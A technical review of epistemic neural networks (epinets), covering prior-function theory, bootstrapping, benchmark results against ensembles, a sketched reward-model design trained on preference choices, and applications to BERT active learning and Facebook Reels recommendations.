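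The 2018 paper on prior functions proves that one can draw exact samples from such a posterior by fitting disturbed data. For each particle, draw a random slope from the prior distribution and keep it fixed. Add fresh noise with variance 1 to each label, and fit a learnable slope to whatever the fixed slope leaves unexplained, with a penalty on its size. In the example, the total slope comes out as

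(sum of the four noisy labels + the fixed random slope) / 5.

Its mean is 4/5, or 0.8, and its variance is (4 × 1 + 1)/25, or 0.2, the same as the posterior's. The four noise terms and the fixed slope each contribute a variance of 1 to the sum.

An epinet produces these disturbances from the index. Each observation i receives a random vector cᵢ of length 1 with as many entries as z, and its label under index z becomes yᵢ + cᵢ · z. The prior network's slope is p · z, where p is another random unit vector. For a Gaussian z, each dot product has a standard Gaussian distribution, so a new z gives a new set of disturbances without another network to train. The fitted slope under index z is

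0.8 + ( c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + p ) · z / 5.

Its variance across indices is the squared length of the sum in brackets, divided by 25. If the five vectors are perpendicular to each other, the squared length is 5 and the variance is exactly 0.2. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular when they have many entries, so the variance approaches 0.2 as the index dimension grows. The table gives its standard deviation around 0.2 over random choices of the vectors:

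| Index dimension | Typical deviation from 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.253 |
| 8 | 0.089 |
| 30 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 |

With an index dimension of 1, every vector is either +1 or −1, and the variance can only be 0.04, 0.36 or 1.

Theorem 4 in the ENN paper extends this calculation to several input features. It assumes Gaussian noise with variance σ² and a Gaussian prior with variance σ₀² on each weight. The base network, the learnable part and the prior network are all linear in the input, and training minimizes

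( f(xᵢ, z) − yᵢ − σ cᵢ · z )² + λ × (sum of squared weights),

averaged over all z and added up over the N observations, with λ = σ²/(Nσ₀²). As the index dimension grows, the distribution of functions across indices converges to the exact Bayesian posterior. The joint predictions then become optimal, even though the loss used only one label at a time. The published proof omits a factor of σ₀ in places, but restoring it leaves the conclusion unchanged.

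### What the theorem leaves out

Osband and colleagues call the theorem a "sanity check". It assumes known noise and prior variances and an exact minimum of the loss. It does not cover preference choices, any fixed index dimension or networks with hidden layers.

The last gap matters for a reward model because an embedding has thousands of entries. In a linear epinet with an index dimension of 30, the possible reward functions vary along at most 30 independent directions. If two features of responses are unrelated and no data bear on either, uncertainty about the two would be uncorrelated under a correct posterior, but the epinet gives them an accidental correlation with a typical size of 1/√30, about 0.18. Ensembles have a similar limit, since the differences among 100 linear heads cover at most 99 directions.

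Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) prove in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* that, as data accumulate, knowing z eventually gives no information about the label, so the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. The result applies beyond linear models, but it assumes that the model can represent the true process and that its weights converge to the correct values, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The result also gives no rate at which epistemic uncertainty should shrink, and an epinet can get that rate badly wrong.

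In the regression example, the variance is 0.2, of which the disturbances to the four labels contribute 4/25, or 0.16, and the prior network contributes 1/25, or 0.04. The standard classification loss, which Osband and colleagues used for their main experiments, doesn't disturb the labels. Leaving the labels undisturbed in the regression example would give a variance of 0.04, one fifth of the correct value.

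Scaling up the prior network's output could correct the variance, but only for one amount of data. Multiplying the output by √5 gives the correct variance of 0.2 after four observations, but it would give 5 instead of 1 with no observations, and 0.0005 instead of 0.01 after 99. A reward model has plenty of data on some kinds of response and very little on others, so no single scale would suit all of them in a linear model of this kind.

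### Bootstrapped losses for noisy labels

The usual remedy is the bootstrap, a family of methods that refit a model to randomly altered versions of its data. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, studied when it helps. They proved that in linear regression, an ensemble with neither prior functions nor bootstrapping has no spread at all, since every particle reaches the same solution. They also proved a lower bound on the error of an ensemble that has prior functions but no bootstrapping, provided that its average prediction is correct. The error is the KL divergence from the true posterior to the ensemble's distribution, and it is at least

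½ × sum over directions of ln[ (1 + average of s) / (1 + sᵢ) ],

where sᵢ is the expected amount of information in the data about direction i, measured as total signal relative to noise. The bound is zero when the data are equally informative about every direction. For two directions with the equivalent of 4 and 99 observations at unit noise, it is about 0.85, whatever scale the designer chooses for the priors.

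Researchers have disagreed about whether bootstrapping helps ensembles. Nixon and colleagues found in 2020 that it might not. The 2022 paper replies that their study used small ensembles and datasets with little label noise, and judged the results by marginal predictions. In its own classification experiments, ensembles with prior functions and bootstrapping did significantly better than ensembles that relied on random starting weights.

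For labels that are categories, adding Gaussian noise makes little sense, so Osband and colleagues give a version that leaves out examples instead. Each example i again has a fixed random unit vector cᵢ. Its loss under index z counts only if

cᵢ · z > Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. Each example is therefore absent for a fraction p of the indices. If p is 0.5, the threshold is 0, and each index uses about half the data. The vectors have to stay fixed during training. If the designer drew new ones at every step, each index would eventually learn from every example, and the differences between indices would fade.

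Bootstrapping is probably more relevant to preference data than to photographs. Osband and colleagues note that people almost always give identical images the same label, so the ImageNet labels contain little noise. Raters agree on some queries and split evenly on others. The 2022 paper recommends bootstrapping for this kind of uneven noise, but its experiments used ensembles, so the case for a bootstrapped epinet on preference data rests on theory and analogy.

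### Which settings matter

Osband and colleagues varied one setting at a time on ImageNet and on the Neural Testbed, a collection of synthetic classification problems. A larger index dimension improved joint predictions on both, as the theorem would suggest. It did not necessarily improve marginal predictions on ImageNet, so a designer who monitored only single-label accuracy could miss the benefit.

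The scale of the prior network strongly affected performance. On the Testbed, joint predictions got worse when the scale was too small or too large, while marginal predictions were better with smaller scales. Tuning the scale on single labels would therefore favour an epinet with too little variation. On ImageNet, performance fell quickly when the scale became too large.

The size of the learnable part mattered less. On the Testbed, the number of hidden layers had little effect, as did their width once it was large enough. A second hidden layer made the ImageNet results worse, though Osband and colleagues suspect that more tuning would have fixed this. The penalty on large weights hurt the Testbed results when it was very small or very large, but its size mattered less on ImageNet. Rescaling the outputs after training to make the predictions more confident improved the ImageNet results, especially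 the joint log loss.

These findings are a reasonable starting point for a reward model, but the best prior scale depends on the units of the output. In a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula gives those units a meaning by converting the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. If the difference between two untrained rewards has a standard deviation of 2, differences one standard deviation either side of zero give probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they give 0.45 and 0.55, so almost every plausible reward function would start out predicting that raters are roughly evenly split.

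### Epinets and Bayesian neural networks

Every Bayesian neural network is an ENN, because the index can supply the randomness for the weights. For example, if a network has one weight with a Gaussian distribution of mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the ENN draws z from a standard Gaussian and uses the weight 2 + 0.5z. The proof in the ENN paper uses a more general transformation that works for any distribution over any number of weights.

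The reverse is not true because an ENN can produce functions that the base network cannot. In the paper's counterexample, the base network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, θ · x, and the ENN adds a term that depends only on the index, giving θ · x + b · z. When every input is zero, the base network outputs zero whatever its weights are, but the ENN outputs b · z, which no distribution over the base network's weights can reproduce.

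This result depends on keeping the base network fixed, because a Bayesian network whose base also included an adjustable constant could match the counterexample. The practical advantage of an ENN is that its designer can choose a source of variation that takes little compute, without having to express it as uncertainty about the base network's weights.

Some ENNs estimate uncertainty poorly. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network, is a popular approximation to a Bayesian neural network and therefore an ENN. Osband and colleagues proved in 2018 that, at a fixed dropout rate, its distribution of predictions is the same however many times every observation in the dataset is repeated.

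### An epinet on a reward model

The parts needed for a reward-model epinet exist in published work. In their BERT study, Osband, Asghari and colleagues fed the last hidden layer of a pretrained language model to an epinet, and *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses the same arrangement. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an epinet that outputs a single number, an estimate of the long-run reward from an action. Asghari and colleagues used an ensemble of heads to build a reward model with an epistemic index, which they trained on pairwise choices. The design described here, which combines these parts into an epinet trained on choices, is hypothetical, and so are the sizes used.

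For one query, a training step would work as follows:

1. Run the backbone on the prompt with each response, which gives two last-layer embeddings. An ordinary linear head turns each embedding into a base reward.
2. Draw one index z. Under that same z, calculate the epinet's correction for each embedding and add it to the base reward.
3. Put the two rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and take the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice.
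4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several indices, average the losses and update the weights.

In symbols, with r(x, z) for the total reward, the loss before any penalty on the weights is

average over z of −ln[ exp(r(chosen, z)) / ( exp(r(chosen, z)) + exp(r(rejected, z)) ) ].

The reward in step 2 comes from the published epinet equations, and the Bradley-Terry loss in step 3 is standard. Combining them by averaging that loss over an epinet's indices is new. A bootstrapped version would give each query one vector cᵢ and skip the query for indices below the threshold. Both responses would share the vector because the noise is in the rater's single choice between them.

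This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so some of the epinet's output would not affect it. Any term that depends only on z cancels, as does any term that depends only on z and the prompt, since both responses answer the same prompt. The term b · z in the counterexample about Bayesian networks also cancels, so it could never be learned from choice data.

If the prior network adds a term that cancels in this way, training on the choices doesn't push the learnable part to offset it, so the term can remain in the individual rewards however much data arrives. The spread of a single reward across indices would then exaggerate the model's uncertainty. A developer could instead measure the spread of reward differences, or subtract, for each index, the average reward of a fixed set of reference responses. The subtraction removes terms that depend on z alone, but removing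 terms that also depend on the prompt requires reference responses to that same prompt.

The epinet would be very small. Suppose that the embedding has 3,584 entries, the index has 30, and the learnable perceptron has one hidden layer of 50 units. The number of learnable parameters is:

| Layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | (3,584 + 30) × 50 + 50 | 180,750 |
| Output | 50 × 30 + 30 | 1,530 |
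| **Total** | | **182,280** |

The last 30 of these, the constants in the output layer, add a term that depends only on z, so they cannot affect any predicted choice. A prior network with the same architecture would hold another 182,280 fixed numbers. The learnable part would add about 0.002% to a backbone of nine billion parameters.

Drawing many indices would also take little computation. Most of the hidden layer's computation is multiplying the embedding by its weights, which doesn't involve z and so needs to be done only once per response. Each additional index takes about 3,000 multiplications in the learnable part and about as many in the prior network. A thousand indices would therefore need about 6 million multiplications, while the backbone needs roughly 9 billion to process a single token, the unit of text that a language model reads.

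However, an ensemble of heads on a shared backbone also adds few parameters. A single head with 50 hidden units has 179,301 parameters, almost as many as the whole epinet, so 100 such heads have about 18 million, or 0.2% of the backbone's total. An epinet saves a lot when the alternative is an ensemble of complete networks, as in the ImageNet comparison. The main reason to choose an epinet over an ensemble of heads would have to be better uncertainty estimates.

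An epinet that receives only the embedding would also be no better than those heads at distinguishing responses that the backbone maps to nearly the same vector. The small convolutional networks in the ImageNet design avoided that problem by processing the image directly. A comparable prior network for text would have to read the prompt and response directly, which requires a more complex design than a perceptron on the last-layer embedding.

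## Prediction benchmarks: epinets against ensembles

Most of the evidence for the epinet comes from classification benchmarks that DeepMind researchers ran between 2021 and 2023. Adding an epinet to a network hardly changed its marginal predictions, but made its joint predictions better than those of an ensemble of 100 complete networks. The implications for reward models depend on how the benchmarks scored joint predictions, which ensembles they included and what they counted as computation.

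### Dyadic sampling

A test of joint predictions needs inputs whose labels are related, and random batches rarely contain any. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* with a bag of 10,000 coins. Each coin has its own probability of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One model predicts 0.5 for every toss and treats all tosses as independent. A better model uses each toss of a coin as evidence about the next toss of the same coin.

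In a batch of ten tosses of randomly chosen coins, the chance that some coin appears twice is about 0.45%. If no coin repeats, the two models make identical predictions, so the better model's joint log loss is on average only about 0.0003 lower than the first model's 6.93.

The same thing happens with high-dimensional inputs. Osband and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a classifier based on a weighted sum of the input's entries. When inputs had five or more entries, the KL divergences of the best possible predictor and one that always predicts 0.5 differed by less than a factor of two, even with batches of 10,000 random inputs.

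Dyadic sampling repeats inputs on purpose. For each batch, the evaluator picks two random inputs, called anchor points, and draws ten times from those two with equal probability. All ten draws land on the same anchor in only 1 batch in 512. In the coin example, a batch with five tosses of each of two coins gives the better model an advantage of 0.74, nearly 3,000 times its advantage on random batches.

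One anchor would not be enough, because a model that treats all the coins as sharing a single unknown bias would get the best possible score on batches from one coin but be useless for choosing between coins. Using two anchors exposes this mistake. The argument for stopping at two is that a model which handles every pair of inputs well will usually handle larger groups too. This is exactly true of Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions and are fully determined by their means and pairwise covariances. The paper concedes that someone could design a model that does well on dyadic batches and badly on very large random ones.

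Repetition also keeps the calculation cheap. For a fixed index z, an input that appears b times with the same label contributes b times the logarithm of that label's probability. The joint log loss of a batch with two anchors is therefore

−ln( average over z of exp[ b₁ ln p(y₁ | x₁, z) + b₂ ln p(y₂ | x₂, z) ] ).

*Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (Antorán, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) used this shortcut to extend the test to larger batches and more anchors without increasing the computation required.

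In the ENN paper, Osband and colleagues worried that a "cheating" model could exploit exact repeats, so they ran a second version on ImageNet in which they randomly cropped and flipped every image in a batch so no two were identical. The joint loss rose for every model, but the epinet kept a large lead over single networks and ensembles.

### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of synthetic problems. A random network with two hidden layers of 50 units each assigns probabilities to two classes, and the labels are drawn from those probabilities. Each method trains on some of the labelled points and predicts others. Because the true probabilities are known, the benchmark can directly measure the KL divergence of the predictions from them. Even an ideal learner would score above zero, because it sees limited data.

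A temperature setting controls the noise in the labels. If the generating network's outputs for the two classes differ by 0.1, the more likely class has a probability of 0.55 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.73 at 0.1 and above 0.999 at 0.01.

The original version used inputs with two entries and random batches of ten, which are informative in so few dimensions. The researchers tuned each method with a grid search, using a score that combined marginal and joint performance. The epinet was not among the methods:

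| Method | Accuracy | Marginal KL | Joint KL, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.792 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Bayes by backprop learns a distribution for each weight. Langevin sampling adds noise to training and saves a long series of networks. With enough computation, this approximates exact Bayesian inference.

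The plain ensemble, whose particles differ only in their starting weights, improved the joint score by 0.011 over a single network. Adding prior functions, with optional bootstrapping, raised the improvement to 0.352, compared with 0.420 for Langevin sampling. Increasing the plain ensemble beyond ten particles made no measurable difference, so a plain ensemble of 100 takes a lot of computation but is a weak baseline for joint predictions. The stronger ensemble had an unusual advantage, because its prior functions came from the same distribution as the networks that generated the data.

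These rankings did not depend much on the generating network. When the researchers changed its width or activation function, joint scores stayed highly correlated across versions, while marginal scores were sometimes negatively correlated.

The 2022 paper on dyadic sampling extended the Testbed to inputs with 10 and 100 entries. Its 180 problems combined three input sizes, four amounts of training data, three temperatures and five random seeds. With 100 entries, scores on random batches of ten were statistically indistinguishable from marginal scores, whereas dyadic batches clearly separated the methods. Prior functions helped most when data were scarce, and the threshold for scarcity rose with the number of entries. This is encouraging for using prior functions in reward models, whose embeddings have thousands of entries.

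Osband and colleagues also tested the seven methods on ten real datasets, ranging in size from 120 flowers to 240,000 handwritten digits. The methods' joint scores on these datasets had a correlation of 0.94 with their joint scores on the Testbed. Seven methods are a small sample, and the study left out large problems such as ImageNet and language modelling.

The ENN paper added the epinet to the extended Testbed. Its base network was the same as one ensemble particle, with an index dimension of 8 and two hidden layers of 15 units in the learnable part. For inputs with 100 entries, these dimensions give:

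| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Base network | 7,702 |
| Learnable part of the epinet | 2,881 |
| Prior networks | 4,376 |
| **Total** | **14,959** |

The total is 1.94 times the size of one particle. Osband and colleagues report that the epinet model made much better joint predictions than a plain ensemble of 100 particles, while all the tuned methods scored similarly on marginal predictions. They also called the epinet's results "compelling" compared with ensembles with prior functions, but they show the losses only in plots, not in a table.

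After a later run over ten random seeds, *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) made the milder claim that the epinet matched large ensembles in joint prediction with orders of magnitude less computation. The safer conclusion from the Testbed is that a small epinet is at least as good as a large ensemble, with far fewer parameters.

The saving in operations is less certain on such tiny networks. The Testbed's original evaluation drew 1,000 functions from each method. With 100 input entries, 1,000 draws from the epinet take about 0.63 million multiplications, even if everything that doesn't involve z is computed once. One pass through each of the ensemble's 100 particles takes about 0.76 million. An epinet saves a lot of computation only when its base network is much larger than the epinet, as it was on ImageNet.

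### ImageNet and CIFAR

ImageNet is a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Osband and colleagues classified them using ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers. They froze each trained ResNet and added an epinet with an index dimension of 30 and one hidden layer of 50 units. For comparison, they trained 100 separate ResNet-50s from different starting weights and combined them into ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.

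For marginal predictions, the epinet made almost no difference to classification error or log loss. Enlarging the ResNet improved these scores more efficiently than enlarging the ensemble. For joint predictions, ensembles gained more from extra size than single ResNets did, but the epinet beat both by what the paper calls "an enormous margin". A ResNet with an epinet outperformed the 100-particle ensemble while using fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's particles.

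The researchers also compared the epinet with four other methods that use a single model. They tuned each one for joint log loss, provided that its marginal loss got no worse than published results:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIMO | trains several subnetworks inside one network | better marginal predictions, no further gain in joint ones |
| Dropout | averages ten passes with random units switched off | worse joint predictions than an ensemble of similar running cost |
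| SNGP | replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process | worse joint predictions than an ensemble of ten, and lower accuracy |
| Heteroscedastic | adds learned, input-dependent noise to the outputs | joint predictions close to those of the 100-particle ensemble |

The epinet did better than all four. On the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it again had no particular advantage in marginal predictions but a large one in joint predictions, even over an ensemble of 100 ResNet-18s.

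The heteroscedastic method scored high, although researchers developed it to model noise in labels, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Osband and colleagues note that its formula is a special form of epinet. The high score suggests a limit of dyadic sampling on ImageNet, where each photograph has only one recorded label, so every copy of it in a batch has the same label.

Suppose a model gives the correct class of a photograph a probability of 0.7, averaged across indices, and the photograph appears five times in a batch. If the probability is 0.7 at every index, the joint probability is 0.7⁵, or 0.17, and the loss is 1.78. If 70% of the indices instead give the correct class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, the joint probability is 0.7 and the loss is 0.36. For a fixed marginal prediction, more variation across indices always lowers the loss on repeats of the same photograph, whether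 or not the variation reflects missing knowledge. Cropping and flipping the copies doesn't remove this effect, because they keep the same label.

Such a model would score poorly on preference data. If seven of ten raters choose the first response to a query, a model that predicts 0.7 at every index has a loss of 6.11 on the ten choices. A model that is completely certain at each index has an infinite loss, because each of its reward functions assigns zero probability to disagreement among the raters.

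The Testbed is a better test than ImageNet of whether a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It draws a new label each time an input appears, so copies of the same input can have different labels. The ImageNet results mainly show that an epinet can produce strongly correlated predictions on a large pretrained network with little extra compute.

### What counts as equal compute

The main ImageNet comparison measures computation by parameter count, as a proxy for memory. A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters and passes 2,048 features to the epinet. The learnable part of the epinet has about 1.63 million parameters, or 6% of the ResNet's total. Nearly all of them are in its output layer, which outputs 30 numbers for each of 1,000 classes.

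Osband and colleagues also counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations needed to make a prediction. With 1,000 indices drawn per image, the epinet accounted for less than half of the combined model's total. The published dimensions are consistent with this. Each draw takes about 1.5 million multiplications in the learnable part and about as many in the matching prior network, so 1,000 draws take roughly 3 billion, compared with roughly 4 billion for one pass through a ResNet-50.

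The combined 7 billion multiplications are fewer than two complete ResNet-50s need, while an ensemble of 100 needs about 400 billion. A comparison at equal compute would therefore match the epinet with only one or two particles. The epinet outperformed the ensemble of 100, which takes more than 50 times as much compute to run.

Training one ResNet and its epinet also takes far fewer passes through the data than training the 100 ResNets, 99 instead of 9,000.

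The user must also choose how many indices to draw. In tests with between 10 and 3,000 indices, even a few draws gave better joint predictions than the ResNet alone, and the loss was still falling beyond 1,000. An application limited to ten draws would not get the full benefit shown in the headline results.

These savings are relative to copies of the whole network. The ImageNet comparison didn't include the relevant alternative for reward models, an ensemble of small heads on the frozen ResNet. The 100 ResNets also had no prior functions, which accounted for most of the ensembles' improvement on the original Testbed. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the epinet's architecture from that of having a prior network.

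### Images unlike the training data

A reward model may have to score responses unlike any in its training data, so its uncertainty estimates need to hold up when the inputs change. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, took the epinets trained on ImageNet and tested them, without retraining, on three harder collections:

- ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.
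- ImageNet-O contains photographs that belong to none of the training classes.
- ImageNet-C contains ordinary test images with 16 types of artificial corruption at five levels of severity.

The epinet was compared with single ResNets and ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s. It had by far the best joint log loss on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. Its marginal predictions were close to those of the base network, with small improvements on some measures. On ImageNet-A its accuracy was below 10%, about the same as its base ResNet's. The ensembles were less accurate than the larger ResNets there, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage because the photographs were chosen to be ones that ResNet-50 misclassifies.

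On ImageNet-O, the models had to tell unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones. The epinet did better than the other models but not much better than random guessing. The ResNets and ensembles were more confident on average about the unfamiliar photographs than about the familiar ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that epinets may be useful but are "far from the complete solution", and suggest stronger priors, for example through training on altered images.

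In the ImageNet-O test, the researchers flagged a photograph as unfamiliar when the highest class probability, averaged over indices, was low. They did not test whether predictions varied more across indices for unfamiliar photographs, though this variation is the epinet's most relevant output. The result is therefore discouraging but not conclusive.

Calibration did not transfer well either. The output rescaling that improved results on ordinary ImageNet images made every model worse on ImageNet-A, and the ResNets and epinets worse on ImageNet-C. A developer who tunes a reward model's uncertainty on familiar prompts could run into the same problem once the language model starts to produce new kinds of responses.

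### Linearized Laplace on the Testbed

The epinet results on the Testbed, ImageNet and CIFAR all come from the team that designed the epinet. Researchers elsewhere have used the Testbed for other methods. Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, tested the linearized Laplace approximation, which adds uncertainty estimates to a single trained network. It uses the curvature of the loss around the trained weights to estimate how much the weights could change while the network still fits the data, and it treats the network's output as a linear function of those changes.

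They used seven of the Testbed's two-dimensional problems and scaled the KL divergence so that predicting 0.5 everywhere scores 1:

| Method | Normalized KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.391 ± 0.171 | 0.916 |
| Ensemble | 0.381 ± 0.163 | 0.916 |
| Laplace, tuned after training | 0.643 ± 0.064 | 0.915 |
| Laplace, tuned during training | 0.567 ± 0.064 | 0.916 |

Both Laplace versions were about as accurate as the single network but had much worse KL scores. Kristiadi and colleagues had expected the method to do at least as well as the network it started from, and they describe the results as preliminary. One possible cause is the probit approximation they used to turn uncertain outputs into probabilities. In its usual form, it handles each input separately, which discards the correlations that a joint prediction needs. But they report comparable results with other approximations,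 so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The plain ensemble again scored almost the same as a single network, as in the original Testbed results, although the margins of error are wide. The study did not include an epinet. In the same paper, linearized Laplace matched or beat a standard Gaussian process at searching for the minimum of several functions, so it guided decisions well on a different kind of task despite its poor Testbed score.

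## Decision tasks and live systems outside preference collection

The linearized Laplace results suggest that better benchmark scores don't always lead to better decisions. DeepMind researchers tested the connection on bandits, small reinforcement learning tasks and text classification. Other groups have since used epinets to recommend videos and to generate varied objects.

### Regret and joint predictions

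In the paper that introduced the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues turned the benchmark's random networks into bandit problems. Each action is a list of random numbers, which a hidden network converts into the probability that the action earns a reward of 1 rather than 0. In the largest version, the learner had 1,000 actions and 50,000 steps. That is only enough to try each action 50 times, so the learner had to generalize from one action to others.

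Every method chose its actions by Thompson sampling, with a new draw at each step. Methods with better joint predictions for ten labels had lower total regret, but the quality of marginal predictions was not significantly related to regret. The prediction scores came from problems with two-entry inputs but were still informative about bandits whose actions had 50 entries. The researchers left out Langevin sampling, the Testbed's best method, because it takes too much computation for online learning.

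That experiment had no epinet. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, also from DeepMind, added one and used actions with 100 entries. It reports these correlations between Testbed scores and bandit performance:

| Testbed score | Correlation | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.01 | −0.23 to 0.21 |
| Joint, ten labels | 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.81 |

A correlation of 0.73 means that joint scores account for about half of the variation in performance. The near-zero correlation for marginal scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because after tuning most of the methods had nearly the same marginal score, which left little variation to correlate with performance. The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that joint predictions matter among methods whose marginal predictions are about equally good.

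The data points also come from only six methods, each run with different random seeds. Three of the six have prior functions, and this one difference may explain much of the correlation.

### Epinet agents

The epinet had the lowest total regret of the six methods, which included a plain ensemble and an ensemble with prior functions, and it led throughout the 50,000 steps. However, the epinet's prior networks were drawn from the same distribution as the hidden reward network. The designer of a reward model doesn't have comparable knowledge of how human preferences arise.

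According to the paper, the epinet needed orders of magnitude less computation than large ensembles. The paper does not describe a separate test against an ensemble limited to the same computation as the epinet, but a smaller ensemble would probably have done no better than a large one. The saving also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Thompson sampling uses one index at a time, so even an ensemble of 100 runs only one particle to choose an action, though it needs extra memory and training. Choosing queries by the variance of predictions, however, requires a prediction from every particle.

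The same researchers evaluated the six methods on bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement learning tasks that test specific abilities. The network estimates the total future reward of each action. The agent draws an index at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, so it follows one plausible set of estimates long enough to try a multi-step plan.

| Method | Result on bsuite |
|---|---|
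| Single network | good on basic tasks, extremely poor on exploration |
| Plain ensemble | similar to the single network |
| Dropout | very similar to the single network |
| Hypermodel | better at exploration, but not on the hardest tasks |
| Ensemble with prior functions | much better at exploration |
| Epinet | similar to the ensemble with prior functions, with much less computation |

Only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved large versions of DeepSea, a group of tasks designed to test exploration. Performance again correlated with joint scores on the Testbed, but not strongly with marginal scores. This correlation is better evidence than the bandit result, because bsuite's tasks do not come from the random networks that generate the Testbed's data.

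On bsuite, the epinet was less robust than other methods to changes in the scale of a task. The researchers had tried to prevent this by taking 100 random actions at the start and using the data to rescale the prior networks' outputs. For a reward model, a developer could similarly calculate the prior network's reward differences on unlabelled response pairs and scale them to a chosen spread, but the bsuite result suggests that some sensitivity to scale would remain.

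An epinet can also support decisions when an agent cannot explore. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* trains agents on a fixed dataset and uses draws from an epinet to build a set of plausible values for each action. This use is closer to penalizing uncertain rewards while tuning a language model than to choosing queries.

### Fine-tuning a language model with fewer labels

The BERT experiment that Osband and colleagues ran at DeepMind is the study closest to reward modelling, because it also used a pretrained transformer and a limited supply of labels. The epinet's index had ten entries, and the learnable and prior networks shared the same architecture, with 50 units per hidden layer.

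At each training step, the procedure drew 40 candidate examples at random, calculated a priority for each one without looking at its label, and trained on the four with the highest priority. Only those four needed labels. The researchers compared four ways to set the priority:

- **Entropy** is highest when the average prediction is spread evenly over the classes.
- **Margin** is highest when the two most likely classes have nearly the same average probability.
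- **Variance** measures how much the predicted probabilities vary across indices.
- **BALD**, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions under each index.

The average prediction is 0.5 in both of the earlier cases, the one where every index gives 0.5 and the one where half give 0.88 and half give 0.12. The entropy is 0.69 for both, so an entropy rule treats them as equally useful. BALD gives 0 for the first case and 0.33 for the second, and the variance summed over the two classes is 0 for the first and 0.29 for the second.

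The tests covered the classification tasks in GLUE, a standard benchmark for language understanding. The baseline was BERT trained on random subsets of 1% to 100% of the data. Osband and colleagues made it demanding by tuning the batch size and learning rate for each subset and picking the best training step in hindsight. The model with an epinet and either variance or BALD matched the baseline's full-data performance with about half the labels, both on MNLI, the largest dataset, and on average across the tasks.

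Most of this saving came from the choice of examples. An epinet model trained on random subsets, as the baseline was, had essentially the same accuracy on MNLI. BERT without an epinet did worse when it chose examples by entropy or margin. It sometimes learned faster at first, but on MNLI it levelled off below the baseline's full-data performance.

An epinet model that used entropy or margin beat the baseline on MNLI, although variance worked better. Osband and colleagues explain that MNLI has fixed labels without noise, so an uncertain average prediction usually means the model has more to learn. Preference data contain real disagreement between raters, so variance should have a larger advantage there. That assumes the model can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which is difficult in practice. Guilhoto and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which the epistemic and aleatoric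 estimates from several modern methods often had rank correlations above 0.94.

Dropout and an ensemble of ten also saved a substantial number of labels. On MNLI the epinet did better than the ensemble, which did better than dropout, but the study did not match their compute. Osband and colleagues say the ensemble needs much more compute than the epinet, but they also say that all their ENNs branch from BERT's last hidden layer, which is hard to reconcile with a large difference in compute. Ten small heads on one shared BERT would add well under 1% to its parameters. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the epinet estimates uncertainty well than that it uses less compute than an ensemble of heads.

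The positive result for ensembles contrasts with a 2022 study of uncertainty estimates for language reward models by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who is also an author of the BERT paper. They concluded that the field might need a new approach to training. The BERT experiment does not overturn that conclusion for reward models, since its labels were fixed classes rather than choices between responses.

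Selecting examples also takes computation, because BERT has to process 40 examples for every four it trains on. This is worthwhile when labels cost more than computation, as they usually do with human raters. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* applies the same combination of BERT, an epinet and active learning to languages with little labelled text.

### A live test on Facebook Reels

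*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first use of an epinet in a live recommendation system. The researchers, from Stanford and Meta, worked on Facebook Reels, a short-video service. "Cold start" refers to recommending new content, which they defined as videos shown to fewer than 10,000 users. Feedback on these videos is sparse because only about 1% of recommendations lead to a like. If a system with only a point estimate underestimates a new video's appeal, it may never show the video and so never correct the mistake.

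Meta's existing model converts each user and each video into embeddings and scores each pair by multiplying their embeddings. Jeon and colleagues added a small network and an epinet that took the embeddings as input. The epinet's index had five entries. For each set of recommendations, the system drew one index and proposed the videos with the highest scores under it. Those proposals competed with proposals from other sources before the user saw any. The model updated every hour on new viewing data.

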